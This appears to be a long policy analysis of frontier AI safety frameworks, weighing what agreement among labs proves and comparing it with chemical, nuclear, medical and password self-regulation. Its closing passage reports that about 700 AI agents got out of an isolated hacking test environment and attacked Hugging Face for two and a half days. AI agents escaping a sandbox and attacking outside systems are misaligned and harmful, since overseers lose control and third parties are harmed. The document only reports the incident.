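None of the four commitments is a capability threshold or a halting condition. Both were central to METR's 2023 proposal, and the 2024 Seoul Commitments included them, though only in general terms. All the signatories except Nvidia had some form of both in the frameworks that METR counted. When companies had to agree on a single page, they apparently left out the parts that could most directly stop them from releasing a model.

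On governance, however, the accord goes further than several signatories had gone on their own. In SaferAI's study, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all scored 10% or less for a board committee that oversees risk, and Google, Meta and xAI also scored 10% for external audit. All four have now promised both. This fits SaferAI's suggestion that the governance gap is mostly a matter of adoption. A company that won't appoint an auditor on its own might do so if its competitors do at the same time. Political pressure probably helped too, since the accord followed a series of AI security incidents that summer.

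The companies accepted mainly a set of new headings. Each company sets its own "minimum internal standards", and the accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions unanswered.

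The December deadlines make the promises easier to check, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. But they specify little about what the auditor must examine, and they set no date for finishing the audit.

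## When agreement among competing firms counts as evidence

Twelve companies can agree on a practice because they all judged well, because most of them copied, or because adopting it required almost no sacrifice. Their agreement deserves a different weight in each case. It is evidence that a practice is adequate (good enough to keep the risk acceptably low) only to the extent that companies are more likely to adopt the practice if it is adequate than if it is not.

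Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(agreement, if the practice is adequate) / P(agreement, if the practice is inadequate)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that firms would agree on a practice if it were adequate, divided by the probability that they would agree on it if it were inadequate. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior odds that the practice is adequate by this ratio gives the updated odds. Someone who starts at even odds and sees evidence with a ratio of 4 should end at 4 to 1, or 80%, while a ratio of 1 would leave the odds even.

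### Three ways for twelve companies to agree

Suppose all twelve companies have adopted some safeguard. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

In the first case, each company studies the question independently and is right 70% of the time, so it adopts an adequate safeguard with probability 0.7 and an inadequate one with probability 0.3. Each adoption multiplies the odds that the safeguard is adequate by 0.7/0.3, and twelve adoptions multiply them by (0.7/0.3)¹², or about 26,000.

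In the second case, the first company judges just as well, but the other eleven copy it. They would have copied a mistake just as readily, so their agreement adds no evidence, and the ratio stays at 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

In the third case, no company copies another, but the safeguard is cheap and good publicity. Each company would adopt it with probability 0.95 if it were adequate and 0.90 if it were not. The ratio is (0.95/0.90)¹², or only about 1.9.

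| How the twelve came to agree | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve independent judgements | 26,000 | 99.996% | 99.97% |
| One judgement and eleven copies | 2.3 | 70% | 21% |
| Twelve independent adoptions of a cheap practice | 1.9 | 66% | 18% |

Update policies, which appear in all twelve frameworks, are probably close to the third case. Agreement among companies that would have included such a policy anyway is weak evidence, even if they decided independently.

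Companies that decline a practice also provide evidence. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. If all twelve companies had judged independently with 70% accuracy, the three refusals would cancel three of the adoptions, leaving a ratio of (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 160. If thresholds were as easy to adopt as the safeguard in the third case, each adoption would multiply the odds by only 1.06, while each refusal would halve them (0.05/0.10). The overall ratio would then be about 0.2, which is evidence against thresholds.

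That conclusion would be too harsh if Cohere, Naver and Nvidia left thresholds out because their models were not near the frontier. Reasons also matter for the six Seoul signatories that METR lists as having no framework. Their lack of one is evidence against the shared practices if they considered and rejected those practices, but it tells us little about them if the companies just never got round to writing a framework.

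### Condorcet's theorem and shared evidence

The optimistic first case goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains the theorem, which applies to a group choosing between a right and a wrong option by majority vote. It assumes that each voter is right or wrong independently of the others, and that all voters have the same chance of being right, which is greater than one half. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three voters and 92% with eleven. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote with eleven voters is right only 25% of the time.

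Companies that have never read one another's frameworks may still not be independent, because they can make the same mistake if they rely on the same research, use the same concepts or run the same kinds of test. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List make a similar point about courts and expert panels, whose members often judge from a single body of evidence. Adding members can't correct a fault in that evidence. If the available tests of AI models misled everyone one time in five, the majority would be wrong one time in five, however many careful companies there were.

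The theorem is hard to repair. One can treat the companies' judgements as independent given the evidence they share, since any remaining differences between those judgements are their own. But each company would then need to be more likely right than wrong whatever the shared evidence was, even when it was misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "fundamental tension" between the assumptions of independence and reliability.

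Even a small chance of a shared fault can make widespread agreement much weaker evidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical laboratory test that is right 70% of the time about whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. However, 1% of pots contain a contaminant that makes the test indicate Britain 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. When repeated tests of one pot all indicate Britain, confidence that it was made there rises until the fifth result and then starts to fall, because a long unbroken run is more likely with a contaminated pot.

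The same figures can describe companies. Suppose each company judges practices with 70% accuracy, but there is a 1% chance that a shared bias would lead each to adopt a practice with probability 0.9, whether or not it was adequate. If five companies all agree, the likelihood ratio is about 21. If twelve agree, it is only about 6, whereas it would be 26,000 with no chance of bias. Twelve independent companies with 70% accuracy would all accept an adequate practice only 1.4% of the time, so their unanimity suggests a shared bias. With 95% accuracy they would all accept it about half the time, and unanimity would be much less suspicious, but probably no one can judge frontier AI safeguards that accurately yet.

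### When a follower adds something

Several companies borrowed from METR's proposal and from one another, but a company's adoption of a borrowed element can still count as evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a layperson should weigh agreement among experts. He calls one expert a "non-discriminating reflector" of another if the first is as likely to adopt the second's beliefs when they are false as when they are true. Such a follower adds no evidence, even if he adopts only 40% of the other's beliefs. A follower who listens to the leader's reasons, thinks of objections the leader missed and finds good answers to them adds some evidence.

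Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this (opinions that aren't independent add nothing) is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even on Goldman's account, a little checking by each company can add a lot of evidence. Suppose eleven companies each consider a practice that another company has already adopted. Each has an 80% chance of adopting it if it is adequate and a 60% chance if it isn't, because its staff sometimes spot the flaw. If all eleven adopt it, each contributes a likelihood ratio of 1.33, and the combined ratio for all twelve companies is about 55. This assumes that the eleven sets of staff don't all overlook the same flaws.

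Anthropic has promised to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and can be matched at similar or lower cost. Anthropic would have to judge whether the safeguard worked before copying it, so a decision to copy would be evidence that it does. Because of the cost condition, affordable improvements are the most likely to spread this way.

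### How sensible companies form a cascade

An information cascade, in which later companies follow earlier ones, can start even if every company does its own research and reasons well. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and 100 diners who arrive one at a time. All the diners start out believing that A is slightly more likely to be better. Each also has a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner infers that the first one's tip favoured A. This cancels out her own tip, so she falls back on the initial belief and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did, as does every later diner. All 100 end up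 in A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) developed the idea independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Their basic model applies equally well to AI companies deciding in turn whether to adopt capability thresholds. In this version, each company has done a private study that is right 70% of the time, and it can see what earlier companies decided but not what their studies found.

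1. Company A's study favours thresholds, so A adopts them.
2. Company B's study is unfavourable. B can tell that A's was favourable, so the two cancel out. B tosses a coin and adopts.
3. Company C's study is unfavourable too. But C knows that A's study was favourable and thinks B's probably was, which outweighs its own. C adopts.
4. Company D's study is also unfavourable. D realises that C would have adopted whatever its study found, so D is in the same position as C was. D adopts, and so does every later company.

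Three of the four studies were unfavourable to thresholds, yet all four companies adopted them. In this model, the chance that twelve companies all adopt is 59.5% if the practice is adequate and 19.5% if it isn't. The ratio is about 3.1, not much higher than the 2.3 for a single company, because only the first two decisions contain any information. The order of the studies also matters, because if the first two had been unfavourable, every company would have rejected thresholds, even if all the later studies were favourable.

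Agreement is weaker evidence when a respected pioneer goes first. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, call someone with slightly better information a "fashion leader". In their model, if the fashion leader goes first, everyone else defers immediately, so the group's behaviour reflects only one person's information. Anthropic may have had this effect when it published the first framework, though the model can't show that it did.

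According to the same review, cascades form most easily when there are only a few options. If companies can choose any point on a scale, the exact point each chooses usually reveals something about its own evidence. The decision to have capability thresholds is a yes-or-no choice, so it could easily cascade, while deciding where to set them is much closer to choosing a point on a scale. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disagree about cyber thresholds, which suggests that they used their own judgement there. If they later agreed on that detail, their agreement would be stronger evidence than their present agreement on headings.

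Cascades also depend on companies seeing only one another's decisions. If they could also see one another's studies, evidence would keep accumulating, and they would eventually settle on the right answer. Later companies' agreement is therefore more informative when earlier companies publish their test results and reasoning, not just their policies.

### What competition changes

In these models, everyone wants only to be right. Companies also want to sell their products, so what a practice costs them affects how much evidence its adoption provides. Suppose a company would adopt an expensive restraint with probability 0.20 if it were adequate and 0.04 if it were not. A single adoption then has a likelihood ratio of 5, which is stronger evidence than all twelve adoptions of the cheap safeguard. A refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.96, or 0.83, so it is only weak evidence that the restraint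 is inadequate, since most companies would refuse it either way.

A company that promises to halt gives up almost nothing until it has a dangerous model it can't make safe, so the promise alone is weak evidence. Agreement on current safeguards also doesn't show that companies would agree on those for the next level. Anthropic found that it could apply its current safeguards on its own at reasonable cost, but warned that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without collective action.

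Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause mainly because of competition, rather than doubts about whether pausing would work. The lack of agreement on unconditional pauses is therefore weak evidence that they are a bad idea.

Competitors share other interests besides cost. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) discuss two models of how managers protect their careers. In one, a manager imitates an earlier manager to gain a reputation for ability. In the other, managers stick to inferior industry standards because employers compare them with their peers. A head of safety at an AI company might likewise prefer the usual framework, because anyone whose unusual framework failed would have to explain why it was different, while a failure of the usual one would mean that every company had been wrong.

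Shared interests can also bias a whole field. Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. But a reader who saw only the company-funded studies would find that they almost all agreed, and could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation.

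When frontier developers agree that a safeguard is *necessary*, outsiders can give this a fair amount of weight, because the safeguard costs the developers money. I think their agreement that a safeguard is *sufficient* should count for much less, even if every company is sincere, because each would like to believe that its safeguards are good enough for it to release its next model.

### Learning without disasters

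Companies have had little chance to develop the 70% accuracy assumed above, because catastrophes are too rare for companies to learn from their mistakes. Suppose an adequate framework leaves a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and an inadequate one leaves 2%. The inadequate framework is twenty times as dangerous, but it still has a 94% chance of going three years without a catastrophe, compared with 99.7% for the adequate one. Three years without a catastrophe therefore give a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 in favor of the framework being adequate.

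Companies can look for feedback in other ways, but it isn't always clear. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on the biological risks from its models, but the results were ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

In theory, cascades are fragile because they rest on so little information that one new piece of public evidence can break them. But if such evidence hardly ever arrives, a mistaken cascade can last for years. People constantly attack filters, and companies can see which attacks succeed, so agreement about how to build a filter can draw on experience that is mostly unavailable for deciding where to set a threshold.

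### Outside tests, dissent and a checklist

A good outside test can be stronger evidence than many adoptions. Suppose a test passes 90% of adequate safeguards and 10% of inadequate ones, so an adequate safeguard is nine times as likely to pass. If the company can hire three independent testers and publish only the best result, an inadequate safeguard has a 27% chance of at least one pass, and the ratio falls from 9 to 3.7. Testers therefore need to be free to publish unfavorable results. When Anthropic submits a risk report for outside review, it asks the reviewers to say publicly whether they disagree with its main claims and why. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

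Dissent between companies can make the remaining agreement more convincing. In the example with a 1% chance of shared bias, twelve adoptions out of twelve gave a ratio of about 6. Eleven out of twelve give about 20, because one refusal makes it less likely that a shared bias drove the adoptions. Gunn and colleagues recount a rule that fits this reasoning from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel. If the judges unanimously condemned a defendant to death, he went free, because unanimity suggested that they had missed something in his favour. The judges also voted in reverse order of seniority, which Bikhchandani and colleagues see as a way to limit the influence of senior judges. A regulator could similarly limit companies' influence on one another by collecting each company's proposed threshold privately before any became public.

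Dissent inside companies is harder for outsiders to see. A framework gives only the company's final position, so a practice that half the safety staff opposed looks the same as one they all supported. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. At a company without such protection, staff silence is weak evidence of agreement.

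Anyone who wants to rely on agreement between companies can start with five questions:

| Question | Agreement is stronger evidence if | Agreement is weaker evidence if |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: did each company reach the practice by its own route? | Each can produce its own analysis and the objections it considered | They used the same template, advisers or tests |
| Cost: has the practice cost them anything yet? | Companies have delayed releases, lost sales or spent heavily because of it | The cost arises only in circumstances that have not occurred |
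| Feedback: would they have noticed if it didn't work? | Attacks, trials or near misses regularly expose failures | A bad version would have had the same record so far |
| Outside testing: has anyone without a stake tried to make it fail? | The testers chose their methods and could publish bad results | The company chose which results to publish |
| Dissent: could people object, and did anyone hear them? | Some did object, and the companies answered them publicly | Objectors risked their jobs, or outsiders saw only the final text |

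## How shared safety practices in other industries held up

Other industries and professions shared safety practices before anyone had properly tested them. Researchers later tested some of these practices, so we can check whether the ones people agreed on worked.

These cases can help explain why one shared practice works and another doesn't, but they can't show how often shared practices fail. There are too few of them to give a rate, and researchers usually study a practice because it is famous or because somebody has begun to doubt it.

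### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public mostly did not tell chemical companies apart, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. No company could repair that reputation alone, so in 1989 the industry's main US trade association made a safety and environmental programme, Responsible Care, compulsory for its members.

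*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme whose codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify what results companies had to achieve. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so.

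Since 1987, US factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, which allowed King and Lenox to check whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They studied 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, over ten years. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business, so that a company wouldn't look badly run just because it was large or its products were dirty to make.

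Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they did not improve any faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but only non-members sped up their improvement after 1990. In King and Lenox's main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. That result is less certain because it was not statistically significant in a second analysis, which relied on the few firms that had joined or left during the period.

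Any such comparison is difficult because firms choose whether to join. If dirty firms join because they need help, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that should not affect the plant they were measuring. In an example from their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but would not directly clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana.

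With this method, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants, enough to cancel more than three years of the industry's average progress. In the draft, they had found increases of only 7–9%, and only in some of their analyses. The estimated harm depends on the method, but neither version of the paper showed that members' plants cut pollution more than similar plants on average.

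The same programme seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents. Their presentation, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, shows that the larger estimate is significant only at the 10% level and that the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. The evidence of a benefit is therefore suggestive but not strong.

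Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think cost explains why the same companies, under the same weak rules, would prevent accidents but not pollution. Accidents expose a company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can prevent some of them with more attention. Cutting pollution takes capital investment, and because several of the pollutants were unregulated, a company might gain little from it. If they are right, a voluntary code works best when it prompts companies to do something that is already in their financial interest.

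The association later replaced its codes and added outside verification, as the Duke Chronicle (2002) reported, but it is hard to show that this worked. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 facilities before and after certification became mandatory in 2005 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study may have missed a real effect, but its result is a reason not to assume that outside audits will make up for a weak code.

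Responsible Care does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began. King and Lenox had pointed out that a trade association can protect its members by changing perceptions instead of the underlying problem. They also worried that a common code acts as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies harder to tell apart. Safety frameworks with the same headings could make it harder to tell good and bad AI companies apart too.

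### Nuclear inspections after Three Mile Island

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. That December, US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety at all their plants. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that INPO has no legal authority over the utilities and relies on peer pressure. It resembled Responsible Care in that respect, and the main difference was that INPO sent people to inspect the plants.

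The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a model for offshore drilling and described how its inspections worked in about 2010. A team of around 20 people inspected each site every two years. They spent two weeks studying its data and two more at the plant, where they watched staff at work and in simulator exercises. Some were permanent inspectors, and others were on loan from the industry but could not come from the utility under inspection.

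INPO then gave the site a grade from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a plant that received a 5 had to shut down. Good grades also brought lower insurance premiums, and a utility that left INPO risked losing its cover from the industry's own insurer.

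The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the clearest example of how much this pressure could do without a regulator. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting pervasive safety problems there. INPO's president told the owner's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low", according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters, but was not satisfied with the response.

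The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to close the plant. The NRC's own documents point to a more immediate cause. According to an NRC notice, one of its regional offices learned on 24 March 1987 that control room operators had been seen asleep on duty. The NRC ordered a shutdown a week later. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) also attributes the order to this information. By the time of the order, more than two years of peer pressure had failed to fix the plant.

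INPO had more influence afterwards. An INPO panel condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and several executives eventually lost their jobs. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Other utilities then had good reason to take a bad INPO report seriously.

The industry's record improved. The oil spill commission reports far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s. It is unclear how much INPO contributed, because there is no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that a programme's effect is hard to identify when almost every firm in an industry joins at once.

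The improvement in nuclear safety may also have other causes. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell note that the NRC began to monitor plants more closely after Three Mile Island. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after utilities sold reactors to independent power producers. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected problems in the data and found a much smaller effect. The oil spill commission cautiously concluded that INPO "does appear to have helped".

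The system also had drawbacks. INPO kept its reports confidential because its officials believed that utilities would be less candid if the public could read them. GAO found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately, so the public might not have learned of those problems. Critics questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry could be impartial. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) described safety-culture problems at nuclear plants over the previous two decades.

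In 1984, a team from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The team focused on how well managers controlled the work and missed weaknesses that soon led to a series of equipment failures. The NRC then had inspectors examine one safety system all the way from design to testing, and ask about management only if they found a fault. An auditor of an AI company faces the same choice between checking that a safety committee exists and trying to get past the safety filters.

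### Medical practices put to the test

Many bad medical practices are slow to disappear, even though doctors see the results of their work much more often than nuclear operators see accidents. In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed the original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. They sorted those that tested a medical practice by whether the practice was new or established and by what the test showed.

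Of 1,344 such articles, only 27% tested something doctors were already doing, according to Advisory Board (2013). That left 363 tests of established practice. HospiMedica gives the results:

| Result | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed: no better than a lesser treatment | 146 | 40% |
| Reaffirmed: better than a lesser treatment | 138 | 38% |
| Inconclusive | 79 | 22% |

The blogger oc1dean (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, highlighted the cooling of patients during brain surgery as one of the reversals. Surgeons reported in 1955 that cooling helped, and half a century later they still used mild cooling in nearly half of all operations on brain aneurysms (weak spots in blood vessels). A large randomised trial in 2005 then found that it did not help.

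Surgeons had performed thousands of operations without discovering this, because one surgeon sees too few patients to detect a modest difference in outcomes. If a treatment raises the share of patients who recover well from 65% to 70%, a trial needs about 1,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A surgeon who performed 50 such operations a year, half with the treatment and half without, would need about 55 years. In practice, surgeons who believe in a treatment use it on everyone they think it suits, so they never make the comparison.

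The study doesn't support Advisory Board's conclusion that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. Researchers are more likely to run a trial of a practice they already doubt than of one like surgeons washing their hands, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. The figure does show that trained, well-meaning professionals can widely accept a practice that does no good, and that tests can either support a practice or count against it.

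Doctors who drop a common practice also risk blame if a patient then does badly. A trial makes it safer to stop.

### Password changes that auditors enforced

For decades, organisations made their staff change passwords every few months. They reasoned, sensibly, that a change would stop anyone who had stolen a password or was slowly guessing it. As early as 1985, US Defense Department guidance recommended limiting how long a password could be used. The payment card industry's security standard later required a change at least every 90 days, so a company that stopped could fail an audit.

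Almost nobody could tell from experience whether required password changes helped. Companies might credit their password rules if they had no break-in, and could usually find some other cause if they did. In 2010, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter of the University of North Carolina used old passwords from more than 7,700 university accounts to test how easily an attacker who knew one password could work out its replacement. With a copy of the encrypted password file, their program found 41% of the new passwords within seconds. For 17% of accounts, five guesses at the login page were enough. People who have to change a password often turn something like "Summer1" into "Summer2".

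In 2017, seven years after the North Carolina study, the US standards agency NIST advised organisations to stop requiring regular password changes and to require a new password only when there was evidence that someone had compromised the old one. Many organisations kept the old rule even after that.

Responsible Care suffered from too little enforcement, but with password changes, enforcement made things worse. Enforcement can keep an easily checked rule in place for a long time even if the rule doesn't work. Auditors could see whether a company changed its passwords, but not whether this kept anyone out, and they penalised companies that stopped.

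### What frontier AI has in common with these cases

The cases differ in whether anyone measured results and whether anyone could make people act on them. Emissions data for chemical companies were public, but the companies faced no penalty for falling behind. Password rules carried penalties even though, for decades, there was little evidence behind the rules. Inspectors visited nuclear plants and a regulator could close them, although it remains uncertain how much each contributed. Andrew King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, also lists a credible outside threat and impartial evaluation as features of effective programmes.

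The US investment banks show what can happen without them. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began a voluntary programme that left the banks to assess their own risks. According to the oil spill commission, the SEC's chairman ended it four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had failed to recognise what a fall in house prices would do to them. The banks could easily have mistaken the quiet years before the crash for evidence that their assessments were sound.

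Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are few enough leading companies for their chief executives to meet together, and a disaster at one would probably damage the reputation of all. But King and Lenox, drawing on the work of Joseph Rees, note that government regulation had reduced competition between nuclear utilities. A utility could help a struggling neighbour without losing customers to it, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. Also, no US agency licenses frontier models, so none can withdraw a licence as a last resort.

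The frameworks' shared elements also differ from one another in ways that mattered in the older cases. The rough comparisons below cover incentives and feedback, not whether each element works.

| Element | Does it serve the company's own interests? | Would the company notice if it failed? | Closest older case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-weight security | Largely, since the weights are worth a great deal | Not always, because a thief can copy a file without removing it | Accident prevention under Responsible Care |
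| Deployment mitigations | Partly, but strict filters also turn customers away | Often, because users constantly try to get round them | Medical treatments, which researchers can test in trials |
| Capability thresholds | They cost little until a model crosses one | Perhaps not until something went badly wrong | Password changes |
| Halting conditions | No, because stopping loses sales | Only once the conditions arose | Pollution cuts under Responsible Care |
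| Governance review | Partly, if it catches expensive mistakes | Not if reviewers look only at procedures | NRC inspections before the Davis-Besse failures |

If the older cases are a guide, companies will keep up model-weight security with relatively little outside pressure, much as chemical companies seem to have reduced their accidents. Halting conditions are the most likely to need someone who can impose a penalty. With capability thresholds, the risk is that a regulator could strictly enforce ones set at the wrong level, as auditors enforced misguided rules on password changes.

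The White House accord of September 2026 is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO because the companies set their own standards and face no penalties. Responsible Care ran for more than a decade before it required outside certification, whereas the AI companies agreed to hire auditors within three months. They have not agreed to show one another the results, and chief executives dreaded that part of INPO's process.

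## Whether developers do what their frameworks say

Researchers could check whether chemical companies kept their promises under Responsible Care because American factories had to report their emissions. Nobody publishes a comparable measure for AI companies, so anyone checking whether these companies follow their frameworks has to rely mostly on what the companies choose to disclose.

### Promises made at the White House

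The most systematic check covers an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments on AI that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple adopted in 2024. These overlap with the later frameworks on testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for every indicator those publications showed it had met.

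The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%, and every member outscored every non-member. The members may have kept more of their promises, or they may just publish more. The commitments also suited them better, since some of the other signatories mostly don't develop models.

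In the White House study, companies scored worst on weight security, with an average of 17%. The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, detection of insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, Google and Amazon each met one, and the other eleven companies met none. Eight of the 16 companies also appear in METR's comparison of frameworks. All eight of their frameworks include weight security, but together the companies met only 8 of a possible 24 indicators. Some of these frameworks came out after the study's cut-off, so a few of the companies may have disclosed more since.

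These scores measure public disclosure, and a company can protect its weights well without telling anyone how. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could help thieves. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more.

The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. The scorers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average of 53.3% could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of the rate of compliance.

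Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and disagreed on 117 before discussing them. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. A promise isn't specific enough to show settled practice if two people who have read the same documents often can't agree on whether the company kept it.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more recent behaviour. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey. The table compares some of the grades with those from December 2025.

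| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Governance, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D+ | D | F |
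| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | – | F | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which crossed a grade boundary. The grades also mix the quality of a company's documents with its conduct. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- for safety frameworks without having published one, and the Future of Life Institute says these two grades largely reflect Chinese regulation.

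The reviewers' comments give more detail about conduct. They found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment. At Google, they could not tell which internal body could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. They advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, staff began using a model widely.

They also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Weaker pledges also make a record of kept promises less informative, because a company that promises to pause only if its competitors do can keep that promise without ever pausing. The grade for Anthropic's framework nevertheless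 rose, and the reviewers praised the company's commitments to outside audits.

Another tracker, run by the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025), covers the promises that 16 companies made in Seoul. At the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework, the group found that most of the companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promises. This is a strict test, since Meta's framework was later found to contain all nine of METR's elements. This tracker also mainly grades documents, because it covers what companies did only where there is evidence of it.

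### Disputes over kept promises

When a company releases a model, it usually decides for itself whether it has followed its framework. Anthropic did so in April 2026, when it said it had not meant its upper biological threshold to be read literally. Outsiders could disagree, but nobody had the authority to overrule it.

The most serious dispute so far is about testing rather than a release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. About 700 AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days.

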